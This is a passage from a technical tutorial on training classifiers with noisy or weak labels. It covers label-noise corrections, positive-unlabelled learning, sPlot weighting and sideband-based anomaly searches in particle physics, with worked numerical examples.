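and $f_1 > f_2$ whenever $\rho_S + \rho_B < 1$. Statisticians call this class-conditional label noise.

### What random mistakes change

The noise lowers the AUC that we measure, but it does not change which classifier has the highest. Take a random message from each pile and ask how often the reported one has the higher score. With probability $f_1(1-f_2)$ the reported message is spam and the other is legitimate, and the answer is the true AUC, $A$. With probability $(1-f_1)f_2$ the classes are the other way round, and the answer is $1-A$. If both messages belong to the same class, it is one half. Adding these up gives

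$$A_{\text{noisy}} = \tfrac12 + (f_1 - f_2)\bigl(A - \tfrac12\bigr),$$

a relation that Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, proved for mixed samples in general. In the mail example, a classifier with a true AUC of 0.95 would appear to have 0.75, and one with 0.90 would appear to have 0.72. The provider can therefore choose between classifiers, or tune one, without a single true label.

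The threshold is a different matter. Write $\eta(x)$ for the probability that an example with features $x$ is signal, and $\tilde\eta(x)$ for the probability that it carries the signal label. Then

$$\tilde\eta(x) = (1-\rho_S)\,\eta(x) + \rho_B\,(1-\eta(x)) = \rho_B + (1-\rho_S-\rho_B)\,\eta(x).$$

For the mail, $\tilde\eta = 0.1 + 0.5\,\eta$. A filter trained on the reports and cut at 0.5 removes only messages with at least an 80% chance of being spam. The cut that makes the fewest mistakes is at $\eta = \tfrac12$, and Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed that this corresponds to

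$$\tilde\eta = \frac{1-\rho_S+\rho_B}{2},$$

which is 0.35 here. The cut stays at one half only if both kinds of mistake are equally likely.

The balanced error, which is the average of the share of signal that a classifier misses and the share of background that it accepts, avoids the problem. Its best cut is where the likelihood ratio is 1, and features that are equally common in both classes are also equally common in any two mixtures of them. So the cut is where $\tilde\eta$ equals the share of examples with the signal label, and finding it doesn't require knowing $\rho_S$ or $\rho_B$. Menon and colleagues proved that no other measure based on the two error rates has this property under arbitrary mixing.

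Another option is to correct the training penalty. If $\ell_S$ and $\ell_B$ are the penalties an example would receive as signal or background, Natarajan and colleagues replace the penalty on an example labelled signal with

$$\tilde\ell_S = \frac{(1-\rho_B)\,\ell_S - \rho_S\,\ell_B}{1-\rho_S-\rho_B},$$

and exchange $S$ and $B$ for an example labelled background. A reported message then costs $1.8\,\ell_S - 0.8\,\ell_B$ and an unreported one $1.2\,\ell_B - 0.2\,\ell_S$. Users report spam with probability 0.6, so the average penalty on a spam message is

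$$0.6\,(1.8\,\ell_S - 0.8\,\ell_B) + 0.4\,(1.2\,\ell_B - 0.2\,\ell_S) = \ell_S,$$

the same as with a true label. With this correction and a simpler one that only weights the two kinds of error differently, they reached over 88% accuracy on artificial data with 40% of the labels flipped.

These corrections need the flip rates, or at least a good guess. If some examples are certainly signal and others certainly background, $\tilde\eta$ ranges from $\rho_B$ to $1-\rho_S$, so the lowest and highest predicted probabilities give both rates. This requires a flexible model, because the output of a linear logistic model can approach 1 for extreme inputs however noisy the labels are. A few outliers can also distort the minimum or maximum, so Menon and colleagues suggest using the 1st and 99th percentiles instead.

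They tested this on a standard collection of spam and legitimate mail, flipping 20% of the labels in one class and 40% in the other. The AUC fell from 0.975 to 0.951. The share of misclassified messages rose from 6.5% to 10.8% with estimated flip rates, and to 10.3% with the true rates. Most of the increase in errors therefore came from learning on noisy labels rather than from estimating the rates.

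### Labels from a telescope's pointing direction

In gamma-ray astronomy, one of the flip rates is known from geometry. Ground-based telescopes record the light from particle showers that gamma rays set off in the atmosphere. Hadrons, mostly protons, set off similar showers and are far more common. Gamma rays from a star remnant arrive from its direction, while hadrons arrive from all directions. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (Pfahler, Bunse and Morik, 2021) uses the direction of each shower as a noisy label.

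The data came from FACT, a telescope that compares six equal regions on a ring in its field of view. One region, called On, contains the source, and the other five, called Off, contain only background. A hadron is equally likely to fall in any of the six, so $\rho_B = 1/6$. The corresponding probability for a gamma ray, $\rho_S$, is unknown, but the labels are informative as long as On holds more gamma rays than the average Off region. The telescope changes the On region every 20 minutes, which helps prevent a classifier from learning the quirks of one part of the camera.

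Astronomers measure the strength of a detection with a formula by Li and Ma. If $n_{\text{on}}$ and $n_{\text{off}}$ showers pass the classifier's cut and $\alpha$ is the ratio of the On area to the total Off area, here 1/5, the significance is

$$\sqrt{2\left[n_{\text{on}}\ln\frac{(1+\alpha)\,n_{\text{on}}}{\alpha\,(n_{\text{on}}+n_{\text{off}})} + n_{\text{off}}\ln\frac{(1+\alpha)\,n_{\text{off}}}{n_{\text{on}}+n_{\text{off}}}\right]}.$$

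With 500 showers in the Off regions, we would expect 100 in On by chance, and finding 200 gives 7.8σ. A cut that accepts every shower leaves too many hadrons for the excess to stand out, and a very strict one leaves too few gamma rays. Pfahler and colleagues chose the cut that maximised the significance, so they did not need $\rho_S$. This cut is sensible for detecting a source, but it will generally differ from the one that misclassifies the fewest showers.

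The researchers trained on 757,993 recordings from five nights of observing the Crab Nebula, expecting only 0.1–1% of them to come from gamma rays. Each recording had 22 features describing the shape and brightness of the image. Random forests (averages of many decision trees) trained on the direction labels reached 25.1σ to 26.4σ, depending on how the researchers grew the trees and chose the cut. The standard method, a forest trained on 240,000 simulated showers with true labels, reached 26.3σ. Repeated runs varied by 0.2σ to 0.4σ, so the best forests of both kinds performed about equally well.

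As a check, they discarded the On region and treated one of the Off regions as On. The significance dropped to between 0σ and 0.3σ, so the procedure did not create an excess where there was no source. The approach requires a source that astronomers already know to be bright. In *Class-conditional Label Noise in Astroparticle Physics*, Bunse and Pfahler (2023) later reported better predictions and considerably less computing.

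### Mistakes that depend on the features

People usually make more mistakes on some examples than on others. A blurred photograph or an early-stage tumour is hard to label, and the flip rates then become functions $\rho_S(x)$ and $\rho_B(x)$. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, studied the case where the rate varies with the features but is the same for both classes and always below one half. Then

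$$\tilde\eta(x) - \tfrac12 = (1 - 2\rho(x))\,\bigl(\eta(x) - \tfrac12\bigr),$$

so the cut at one half is still correct, but the ranking may not be. Suppose one message has a 90% chance of being spam and a flip rate of 0.4, and another has a 70% chance and a flip rate of 0.1. Their values of $\tilde\eta$ are 0.58 and 0.66, in the wrong order. Class-conditional noise does the opposite: it preserves the ranking and moves the cut.

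The ranking survives if mistakes become rarer as the true class becomes more certain, and if the two flip rates don't differ in a way that reverses the order. This is a reasonable description of careful human labellers, but not of someone who systematically mistakes one obvious kind of signal for background.

No algorithm can learn the right answer from labels that are usually wrong for some kind of example, unless it has other information. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, made this precise with a quantity they call relative signal strength. For two classes it is

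$$\max\left\{\frac{\tilde\eta(x) - \tfrac12}{\eta(x) - \tfrac12},\ 0\right\},$$

which is zero wherever the more common label is the wrong one. Suppose this strength exceeds $\kappa$ for all but a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples. In the worst case, any method trained on $n$ noisy labels then makes at least about $\varepsilon/2 + 1/(\kappa\sqrt n)$ more errors per example than the best possible classifier, leaving out a constant on the second term. Ordinary training that ignores the noise comes close to this limit, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $\varepsilon/2$.

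This result seems to contradict the case for correcting the threshold because the two make different assumptions. The bound covers every kind of noise of a given strength, whereas the correction relies on knowing that the flip rates are the same for all messages of a class. In the mail example, users report fewer than half of the messages that have a 50–80% chance of being spam, so a classifier that ignores the noise treats them all as legitimate. The correction fixes this if the flip rates are the same within each class, but can make things worse if they aren't.

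Experiments with more than two classes show how much the pattern of labelling mistakes matters. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise nine types of tissue on microscope slides. With half the labels wrong, the accuracy of ordinary training peaked at 93.8% when the wrong labels were chosen at random, but at only 76.6% when they were plausible mistakes generated by another network. Plausible mistakes do more harm because they concentrate on a single wrong class, whereas random ones spread over many classes and leave the true class as the most common label. By the end of training, accuracy had fallen to 52% with random mistakes and 57% with plausible ones, as the networks memorised the wrong labels.

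Methods designed for noisy labels helped a lot in that test. Co-Teaching, in which each of two networks selects its lowest-loss examples to train the other, raised the 76.6% to 91.9%. But Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, found a kind of noise on which it fails. They produced labelling mistakes by degrading small photographs before a pool of classifiers labelled them, whereas the mistakes in an existing benchmark came from poor classifiers. The networks in the comparison below trained on the undegraded photographs.

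| Source of the mistakes | Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor classifiers | 47.8% | 63.3% | 65.8% | 57.8% |
| Pixel noise in the photographs | 49.2% | 60.6% | 44.9% | 45.8% |

Co-Teaching and DivideMix assume that a wrong label is hard to fit and so produces a large penalty. In the degraded photographs, many different objects looked like frogs. The share of photographs labelled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the photographs with that label showed a frog. Such consistent mistakes are easy to fit, so the methods kept many of them and discarded correct labels.

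### When only one class has labels

Sometimes labels are wrong in only one direction. For example, a hospital's records may list patients with a confirmed infection, while the remaining patients include healthy people and infected people whom nobody tested. Learning from such data is called positive-unlabelled learning, where the positives are the signal. It is the noisy-label problem with $\rho_B = 0$.

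Elkan and Noto, in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008), found a simple relation between the probability of having a label and the probability of being signal. Background examples never have a label, so

$$P(\text{labelled} \mid x) = P(\text{labelled} \mid S, x)\,P(S \mid x).$$

Their key assumption is that the labelled examples are a random draw from all signal. The first factor is then a constant, $c$, and

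$$P(\text{labelled} \mid x) = c\,P(S \mid x).$$

If doctors have confirmed a fifth of all infections, $c = 0.2$. A classifier trained to separate confirmed patients from everyone else can then score a patient at most 0.2. Dividing the score by $c$ gives the chance of infection, so 0.12 means a 60% chance and 0.1 means an even chance. The division doesn't change the ranking of patients.

The assumption fails if doctors mainly test people with severe symptoms. Suppose they confirm half of the infections among patients with a bad cough but 5% among those with a rash. If 30% of the patients with a cough and 90% of those with a rash are infected, the classifier's scores are $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ and $0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.045$. The classifier ranks the cough higher because it has partly learned whom doctors test. More records of the same kind would only reinforce this ranking.

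How people collected the data also matters. Elkan and Noto's formula describes a single population in which some of the signal has labels. Often the confirmed cases come from a separate source, such as a national registry, and the unlabelled sample is a random draw from the whole population. The classifier then estimates the ratio between two samples with signal fractions of 1 and $\pi$. If these are equally large, a score of $h$ means

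$$P(S \mid x) = \pi\,\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}.$$

With $\pi = 0.3$, a score of 0.12 now means a 4% chance of infection instead of 60%.

### A penalty that can fall below zero

With separate samples, it is possible to estimate a classifier's average penalty without any labelled background. Let $p_U$ be the distribution of features in the unlabelled sample. It is a mixture of signal and background, so $(1-\pi)\,p_B = p_U - \pi\,p_S$. Substituting this into the usual average penalty gives

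$$R = \pi\,\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_S] + \Bigl(\mathbb{E}_U[\ell_B] - \pi\,\mathbb{E}_S[\ell_B]\Bigr).$$

The term in brackets counts every unlabelled example as background, then subtracts the hidden signal's contribution. This is Lu and colleagues' formula for two unlabelled samples, with signal fractions of 1 and $\pi$. It is unbiased, meaning it gives the right answer on average for any fixed classifier.

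The estimate becomes misleading when we search for the classifier that minimises it on a finite sample. The term in brackets estimates the penalty on background, which can't be negative. But a flexible network can make the estimate negative by memorising the labelled examples, scoring each of them near 1 and every unlabelled example, including the hidden signal, near 0. With cross-entropy, a score of 0.999999 makes $\ell_B$ about 13.8. If $\pi = 0.3$, the subtracted term is then about −4.1, and the other terms are close to zero. Pushing the labelled scores closer to 1 lowers the total without limit, although the classifier has learned only which examples have labels. van Rooyen and Williamson note that the corrected penalty for noisy labels can also be negative even if the original penalty never is.

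Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, proposed replacing the term in brackets with zero whenever it is negative. A network then cannot lower the estimated risk by memorising labels to push that term below zero. The replacement makes the estimate slightly biased, but the bias disappears as the samples grow.

### The share of signal may be impossible to determine

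The penalty above requires the class share $\pi$. As *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) points out, the class share replaces the noise rate in positive-unlabelled learning and must be known or estimated. The data alone may not determine it.

Suppose a blood marker is high in 80% of patients with a confirmed infection and in 44% of the general population. If 40% of the population is infected, 20% of healthy people must have a high reading, since $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.44$. But the same data fit an infection rate of 20% with high readings in 35% of healthy people, or a rate of 55% with high readings in none. Any rate from 0 to 55% fits, and a larger sample would not narrow the range.

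The upper end of the range is

$$\pi_{\max} = \min_x \frac{p_U(x)}{p_S(x)},$$

here $0.44/0.80 = 0.55$. It equals the true share only if some feature values occur practically only in signal, which is one half of the mutual irreducibility condition. Otherwise the background contains a component that looks just like signal, and the method counts it as signal. The condition concerns classes that nobody has seen in pure form, so it has to come from knowledge of the subject. Adding informative features can make it more plausible, but a rare region of pure signal is also hard to measure, because the minimum then rests on very few examples.

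Jet topics needs both halves of the condition because neither of its samples is pure. In *Weak supervision for quark/gluon tagging in CMS Open Data*, Dolan, Gargalionis and Ore compared three estimates of the quark share for the same real collisions.

| Method | Z boson and a jet | Two jets |
|---|---|---|
| True labels in simulation | 74.0% | 30.1% |
| Jet topics | 65.1% | 27.3% |
| Jet topics combined with simulation | 78.4% | 32.9% |

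Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. If the simulated shares were correct, a failure of irreducibility could explain the lower values from jet topics. The method would return these values if about an eighth of the quark distribution had the same shape as the gluon distribution, so that no feature value came only from gluons.

### Simulated signal against real data

Physicists searching for a hypothetical particle have no confirmed examples of the signal, but they can simulate them. In *Strong CWoLa*, Klein, Leigh and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to separate simulated signal from real data. The simulated sample has a signal fraction of 1 and the real data have an unknown fraction below 1, so the mixed-sample theorem applies even if the data contain no signal. This is positive-unlabelled learning with simulated positives. It avoids the usually larger and harder task of simulating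 the background.

They tested the idea on jet pairs, with a signal from a 3,500 GeV particle decaying into particles of 500 and 100 GeV. Background events simulated with Pythia stood in for real data, and events simulated with Herwig stood in for an imperfect background simulation. They added 0, 1,700 or 5,000 signal events to the stand-in data. With a perfect background estimate, 1,700 signal events would give a significance of 5σ, the usual standard for a discovery in particle physics.

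The new method matched or outperformed the traditional one, which trains on simulated signal and simulated background, and the hidden signal did little harm, as the theory predicts. An excess of 1,700 events at 5σ implies about 116,000 background events in the mass range around the signal, so the signal fraction there is only about 1.4%, and the two training samples differ in signal fraction by nearly 99 percentage points. Giving the classifier up to 100 particles per jet instead of a few summary features improved performance considerably. Pretraining the networks to fill in missing particles removed most of the difference between the two methods.

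The test does not cover the most obvious way the method could fail. Pythia produced both the signal and the stand-in for real data, and both passed through the same simulated detector. In an actual search, simulated signal would differ from real data wherever the simulator is wrong, and a network could use those differences to separate the samples. The labelled examples would then no longer be a random draw from the real signal, as in the hospital that mainly tests people with a cough. Klein and colleagues did not include errors in the simulated signal and say that a real analysis would have to account for them. The search would also still need an estimate of how much background passes the cut.

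### Subtracting the sidebands

If the signal forms a known peak in mass, physicists can obtain its features from the data without a simulation. Suppose there are 1,000 events in a mass window around the peak and 800 in sidebands that are twice as wide in total. If the background is spread evenly, the window contains half as many background events as the sidebands. Giving each window event a weight of 1 and each sideband event a weight of −0.5 leaves

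$$1000 - 0.5 \times 800 = 600$$

signal events. The statistical uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, $\sqrt{1000 + 0.25 \times 800} \approx 35$.

The same weights work for any other feature. Suppose 80% of signal and 20% of background events have a high value of some feature. The window contains 560 such events and the sidebands contain 160, so the weighted count is $560 - 0.5 \times 160 = 480$, which is 80% of the 600 signal events. The weighted collection has the distribution of pure signal even though no single event has a label.

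The subtraction works only if the background in the sidebands has the same features as the background in the window. If 30% of the sideband events had a high value instead of 20%, the subtraction would give $560 - 0.5 \times 240 = 440$, or 73% of the signal instead of 80%. Sidebands of equal width on both sides cancel any trend that is linear in mass, because the excess on one side makes up for the deficit on the other, but they do not cancel a curved trend.

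### sPlot weights

Sideband subtraction treats all events in the window alike, although those at the centre of the peak are more likely to be signal than those at its edge. Pivk and Le Diberder (2005), in *sPlot*, introduced weights that vary smoothly. The method starts with a fit to a control variable such as the mass $m$, in which the signal and background have known shapes $g_S(m)$ and $g_B(m)$. The fit gives the numbers of signal and background events, $N_S$ and $N_B$. Each event then receives the signal weight

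$$w_S(m) = \frac{V_{SS}\,g_S(m) + V_{SB}\,g_B(m)}{N_S\,g_S(m) + N_B\,g_B(m)},$$

where $V$ is the inverse of a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are sums over all events $i$:

$$(V^{-1})_{jk} = \sum_i \frac{g_j(m_i)\,g_k(m_i)}{\bigl(N_S\,g_S(m_i) + N_B\,g_B(m_i)\bigr)^2}, \qquad j,k \in \{S, B\}.$$

Exchanging $S$ and $B$ in the first formula gives the background weight $w_B$, and the two weights of an event add up to 1.

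The formula contains sideband subtraction as a special case. Treat the window and the sidebands as the only two values of $m$. All of the signal is in the window, so $g_S$ is 1 there and 0 in the sidebands. A third of the background is in the window, so $g_B$ is 1/3 there and 2/3 in the sidebands. With $N_S = 600$ and $N_B = 1200$, the matrix has the entries $V_{SS} = 1200$ and $V_{SB} = -600$. The signal weights are

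$$\frac{1200 - 600/3}{1000} = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0 - 600 \times 2/3}{800} = -0.5,$$

the same as before.

The weights work because their average is 1 over the signal and 0 over the background. For the background in the example, $\tfrac13 \times 1 + \tfrac23 \times (-0.5) = 0$. If we add up the weights of all events with features $x$, the signal weights sum to the number of signal events and the background weights cancel. But this holds at each $x$ only if the background events with those features have the same mass distribution as the background as a whole, and similarly for the signal. Within each class, the features must therefore be independent of the control variable. Neither the mass nor anything closely related to it, such as the total energy of the two jets, can be a feature.

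Dembinski, Kenzie and colleagues (2021) relaxed this requirement in *Custom Orthogonal Weight functions (COWs) for Event Classification*. The background can be a sum of several components, each with its own mass shape, as long as the features are independent of mass within each component. Weights that average to zero over each of these shapes then remove the whole background, even though its features vary with mass overall. Each additional shape makes the weights larger and the result noisier, and an analyst still has to know which shapes to include.

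### Training with negative weights

To train a classifier on weighted data, one can enter every event twice, as signal with weight $w_S$ and as background with weight $w_B$. In the example, a sideband event has the weights −0.5 and 1.5, so its cross-entropy penalty is

$$0.5\log h(x) - 1.5\log\bigl(1-h(x)\bigr).$$

This goes to minus infinity as $h(x)$ approaches 0. In a region with many events, the positive weights of the window events prevent this. Among the 720 events with a high feature value, the signal weights add up to 480 and the background weights to 240, so the best score is 2/3, the true share of signal. But with dozens of features, a flexible network can isolate individual sideband events and lower the total penalty indefinitely by pushing their scores toward 0. Decision trees have a related problem, because the weights in a small leaf can have a negative sum.

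Borisyak and Kazeev (2019), in *Machine Learning on data with sPlot background subtraction*, avoid negative weights in the training penalty. Among events with features $x$, signal events have an average weight of 1 and background events an average of 0, so the average of $w_S$ is $P(S \mid x)$. A network can learn this average by ordinary regression, predicting $w_S$ with the penalty $(h(x) - w_S)^2$, which is never negative, whatever the weight. For the 720 events above, the average weight is $480/720 = 2/3$.

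Their other method skips the weights and uses the mass shapes directly. It minimises

$$-\sum_i \log\Bigl[h(x_i)\,g_S(m_i) + \bigl(1-h(x_i)\bigr)\,g_B(m_i)\Bigr],$$

which makes the observed masses as probable as possible given the features. For the same events this also gives 2/3. Both methods let physicists use standard software, but a network can still overfit with either, and both assume that the features are independent of mass within each class.

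## Control regions and sidebands as reference samples

Sideband subtraction and sPlot need a peak at a known position. To search for an unknown particle, physicists need a reference sample that resembles the background in the signal region. Simulations of collisions that produce only jets are often not accurate enough, so physicists build the reference sample from other parts of the same data. The methods for doing this estimate a relationship, such as a ratio or a trend, where there is little signal and assume that it still holds in the signal region.

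### Counting events in four regions

The simplest method estimates only the number of background events. Suppose physicists are looking for pairs of Higgs bosons in which each boson decays into two bottom quarks. Such an event has four jets from bottom quarks, and the jets form two pairs with masses near 125 GeV. Software tags the jets that seem to come from bottom quarks. Two selections, one on the masses and one on the number of tags, then divide the events into four regions:

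| | Both masses near 125 GeV | Other masses |
|---|---|---|
| Four tags | A (signal region) | C = 150 |
| Three tags | B = 200 | D = 3,000 |

If the two selections are independent for background events, the ratio of four-tag to three-tag events is the same at all masses. The expected background in the signal region is therefore

$$A = B \times \frac{C}{D} = 200 \times \frac{150}{3000} = 10.$$

The relative uncertainty from the three counts is $\sqrt{1/200 + 1/150 + 1/3000} = 11\%$, so the estimate is 10 ± 1.1. If the signal region contains 25 events, about 15 of them need another explanation.

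The method assumes that the selections are independent and that the other three regions contain hardly any signal. If background events near 125 GeV were 1.5 times as likely to have four tags, the true background would be 15 instead of the estimated 10, but the other three counts would be the same. If 20 of the 200 events in region B were signal, the correct estimate would be 9, and the method would slightly understate the excess.

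Independence can also fail for a mixture of backgrounds even if it holds for each one. Suppose 1,000 events pass each selection 10% of the time and 1,000 events of another kind pass each selection 50% of the time. On average, 10 + 250 = 260 events pass both selections. But 340 events pass only the first, 340 pass only the second, and 1,060 pass neither, so the formula gives 340 × 340 / 1,060 ≈ 109. An event that passes one selection probably belongs to the second kind, which makes it more likely to pass the other.

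### Carrying a ratio or a shift into the signal region

To train a classifier, physicists need to know the features of background events as well as their number. *Background Modeling for Double Higgs Boson Production* (Manole, Bryant and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of estimating the background in searches for Higgs pairs.

One way to model the background is to learn a density ratio in the control region. A classifier with output $h(x)$ learns to separate four-tag from three-tag events at masses away from 125 GeV. The ratio $h(x)/(1-h(x))$ then estimates the number of four-tag events per three-tag event with features $x$. Weighting each three-tag event near 125 GeV by this ratio gives the background template.

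Suppose the only feature is whether the jets have high or low energy:

| Sample | High energy | Low energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tags, other masses | 750 | 2,250 | 3,000 |
| Four tags, other masses | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Three tags, near 125 GeV | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The ratio is 0.08 for high-energy events and 0.04 for low-energy ones, so the template has 8 + 4 = 12 events, 67% of them with high energy. The simple count gives 10 because it applies the average ratio of 0.05 to every event. It assumes that the ratio of four-tag to three-tag events is the same in both mass regions, whereas the weighted version assumes this only for events with the same features.

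With realistic features, that assumption requires extrapolation. The masses that define the signal region depend on the energies and directions of the jets. If the classifier also uses these energies and directions as features, the signal region contains combinations of them that never occur in the control region.

The other way uses optimal transport, which finds how to turn one distribution into another with the least total movement. It learns from three-tag events how the features change from the control region to the signal region, then applies the same change to four-tag events. In the example, the share of three-tag events with high energy rises from 25% to 50%, which means moving a third of the low-energy events into the high-energy group. Moving a third of the low-energy four-tag events in the same way raises the high-energy share from 40% to 60%. This method assumes that the shift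 between the two mass regions is the same for three-tag and four-tag events.

For the simple count, carrying over either change gives the same result, because 200 × (150/3,000) = 150 × (200/3,000). But for the features, the density ratio predicts 67% and optimal transport predicts 60%. Manole and colleagues suggest using each method to check the other, since they rely on different assumptions.

### A sideband search, step by step

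Collins, Howe and Nachman (2018), in *Anomaly Detection for Resonant New Physics with Machine Learning*, used sidebands as the reference sample in a search for particles of unknown mass:

1. Choose a variable in which the signal should form a peak, such as the mass of a jet pair, and other features that do not depend on it in background events.
2. Choose a window around one possible mass.
3. Choose sidebands close enough to the window that the background there has nearly the same features.
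4. Divide the events randomly into several equal parts. For each part, train a classifier on the other parts to separate window events from sideband events, then keep a fixed share of the part's events, those with the highest scores.
5. Merge the events kept from all the parts. Fit a smooth curve to their masses outside the window and compare the number of events inside with the curve.
6. Move the window and repeat from step 2.

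The mixed-sample theorem implies that the best classifier for this task also separates signal from background. Physicists apply this classifier to events at all masses. The background events that pass should still follow a smooth curve, while any signal events that pass cluster in the window. Dividing the data in step 4 prevents a classifier from creating a false peak by selecting window events it has memorised.

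A search that tries many cuts on the jets gives random fluctuations many chances to look like a signal. In this procedure, the cut on each event comes from a classifier trained on other events, so the extra chances come mainly from scanning the mass. Reusing the parts of the data in turn can still introduce a subtler bias.

Collins and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated jet pairs. They added a 3,000 GeV particle that decays into a W boson and a new 400 GeV particle, which decays into two W bosons. One jet has two prongs, or dense clusters of particles, and the other has four. The classifiers used six features of each jet, including its mass, the number of charged particles and several measures of how many prongs it has.

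The window held roughly 500 signal events and 79,000 background events, so $S/\sqrt{B}$ was only 1.8 and no peak was visible. After a cut that kept 0.2% of events, the excess had a significance of 7σ. A cut with efficiencies $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_B$ multiplies $S/\sqrt{B}$ by

$$\frac{\varepsilon_S}{\sqrt{\varepsilon_B}}.$$

If 0.2% of the background passes, keeping about 17% of the signal is enough to raise the significance from 1.8 to 7. Without the added signal, the search found no significant peak.

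The selected events also showed what the classifier had found. Their heavier jets had masses around 400 GeV, few charged particles and a four-prong structure. Physicists could use such properties to design a dedicated search.

### The first search on real collisions

*Dijet resonance search with weak supervision using √s=13 TeV pp collisions* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2020) reported the first search of this kind on real data. It used 139 inverse femtobarns, enough collisions for a process with a cross section (a measure of how often collisions produce it) of 1 femtobarn to have occurred about 139 times.

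The only features were the masses of the two jets. These depend somewhat on the mass of the pair, so the physicists replaced each jet mass with its percentile among jets in the same range of pair masses. This made the distribution of individual jet masses the same in every range but preserved the relation between the two masses in each event. For example, a new particle that always decays into particles of 200 and 400 GeV would still produce a cluster of similar events.

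The physicists searched pair masses from 2.28 to 6.81 TeV in six windows and trained 60 networks for each. They kept either the top 10% or the top 1% of events. The largest excess was 3.0σ near 2.5 TeV, a local significance that does not account for how many other places a fluctuation could have appeared. The positive deviations across all the windows were together consistent with chance at the 1.5σ level.

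The physicists also added simulated signals to the real data and retrained the networks. The networks then usually favoured combinations of jet masses close to the correct ones, whereas without an added signal they favoured random combinations.

For some masses, the resulting upper limits on the cross section were up to 10 times stricter than those of an inclusive search, which looks for a peak in the pair mass without selecting on jet structure. Part of this gain came from using wider jets rather than from machine learning, because the narrower jets in the inclusive search miss some of the decay products of heavy particles. For a 5 TeV particle decaying into two 80 GeV particles, the networks failed to identify the signal, and the limits were weaker than earlier ones.

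### Correcting the sidebands

Two jet masses provide very little information, but many other features change with the mass of the pair. Suppose 20% of pairs just below the window contain a wide jet, compared with 30% just above it. We would expect about 25% in the window. But higher masses are rarer, so the lower sideband contains many more events. For one window in a later CMS search, the lower sideband had about 14 times as many events as the upper one. Simply combining such sidebands would give a share of 21%, and a classifier could learn to prefer wide jets even if there were no signal.

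In this example, giving the two sidebands equal total weight brings the share back to 25%. As in sideband subtraction, though, this would not correct for a curved trend, so several methods build a background template for the window.

**CATHODE** (classifying anomalies through outer density estimation) learns how the features are distributed at each mass. It uses a normalizing flow, a network that learns a reversible transformation between real data and a simple distribution, such as a normal one. Running the transformation in reverse turns random numbers into artificial events. The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Machine-learning techniques for model-independent searches in dijet final states*, describes three steps:

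1. Train the flow on all events outside the window, with the pair mass as an additional input.
2. Draw masses from the distribution of masses inside the window, and have the flow generate features for each. Since the flow has not trained on events with these masses, it has to interpolate.
3. Train a classifier to separate the real events in the window from the artificial ones.

In the example, the flow would learn that the share of wide jets rises from 20% to 30% and generate events with a share of about 25%. It can generate as many events as needed, and CMS generated four for every real event in the window, which reduced random fluctuations in the template.

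**SALAD** (simulation-assisted likelihood-free anomaly detection) corrects simulated events. A network $A$ learns to separate real from simulated events in the sidebands, using the features and the pair mass. Each simulated event in the window then receives the weight

$$w = \frac{A}{1-A},$$

which estimates how common such events are in real data relative to the simulation. Suppose the simulated shares of wide jets are 16% below the window, 20% inside it and 24% above it. Real pairs are 1.25 times as likely to contain a wide jet in both sidebands, so the corrected share in the window is 1.25 × 20% = 25%. This is the same approach as the density ratio for Higgs pairs, with simulated events in place of three-tag events.

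**CURTAINS** (constructing unobserved regions by transforming adjacent intervals) changes real sideband events so that they resemble events in the window. The version that ATLAS used works as follows:

1. Train a normalizing flow to learn the distribution of features at each mass in the sidebands.
2. Train another flow to transform the features of events at one sideband mass into those at another.
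3. Fit a smooth curve to the masses in the sidebands, extend it across the window and draw new masses from it.
4. Give each sideband event one of these masses and transform its features to match.

In the example, one in 16 of the lower-sideband pairs without a wide jet would gain one, and one in six of the upper-sideband pairs with a wide jet would lose it. In both groups, 25% of pairs would then have a wide jet. With continuous features, the flow shifts each event slightly. Repeating the last step with different masses produces a larger template.

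| Method | Source of the reference events | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sidebands | Real sideband events | The background features do not depend on mass |
| CATHODE | Artificial events from a flow | The distribution of the features changes smoothly across the window |
| SALAD | Simulated events in the window | The ratio of real to simulated events changes smoothly across the window |
| CURTAINS | Transformed sideband events | Transformations learned between sideband masses also work for masses in the window |

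All four need sidebands with little signal. SALAD also needs a simulation that covers every kind of background event in the data, since reweighting can't create missing events. CATHODE and CURTAINS don't need a simulation, but there must be enough real events to train their flows. CMS left out CATHODE's highest mass window because there were only 144 events above it.

Plain sidebands are still useful when there are many features. In a simulation study, Das, Hein and colleagues (2026), in *Kitchen Sink Anomaly Detection*, compared them with a perfect template, drawn from the true background distribution in the window. They used six kinds of signal and trained ensembles of decision trees. The table shows the average value of $S/\sqrt{B}$ before any cut that was needed to reach 5σ afterwards:

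| Number of features | Perfect template | Plain sidebands |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.45 |
| 56 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| 1,034 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

With 120,000 events in the window, 0.53 corresponds to about 180 signal events and 0.40 to about 140. Adding features therefore helped much more than perfecting the template. These figures are optimistic for a real search, because the window was centred on the correct mass and the calculation included only statistical uncertainties. Das and colleagues say that extending CATHODE and CURTAINS to feature sets this large is a challenge for future work.

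Another option is to generate all the particles in an event instead of a list of features. Athanasakos, Grieninger and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Full-event anomaly detection for new physics searches at the Electron-Ion Collider*, for a planned collider that will collide electrons with protons and heavier nuclei. They adapted a network trained on LHC jets to generate complete background events, using the sidebands around a simulated 40 GeV particle. A classifier trained with these artificial events still enhanced the signal substantially.

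### ATLAS with two templates

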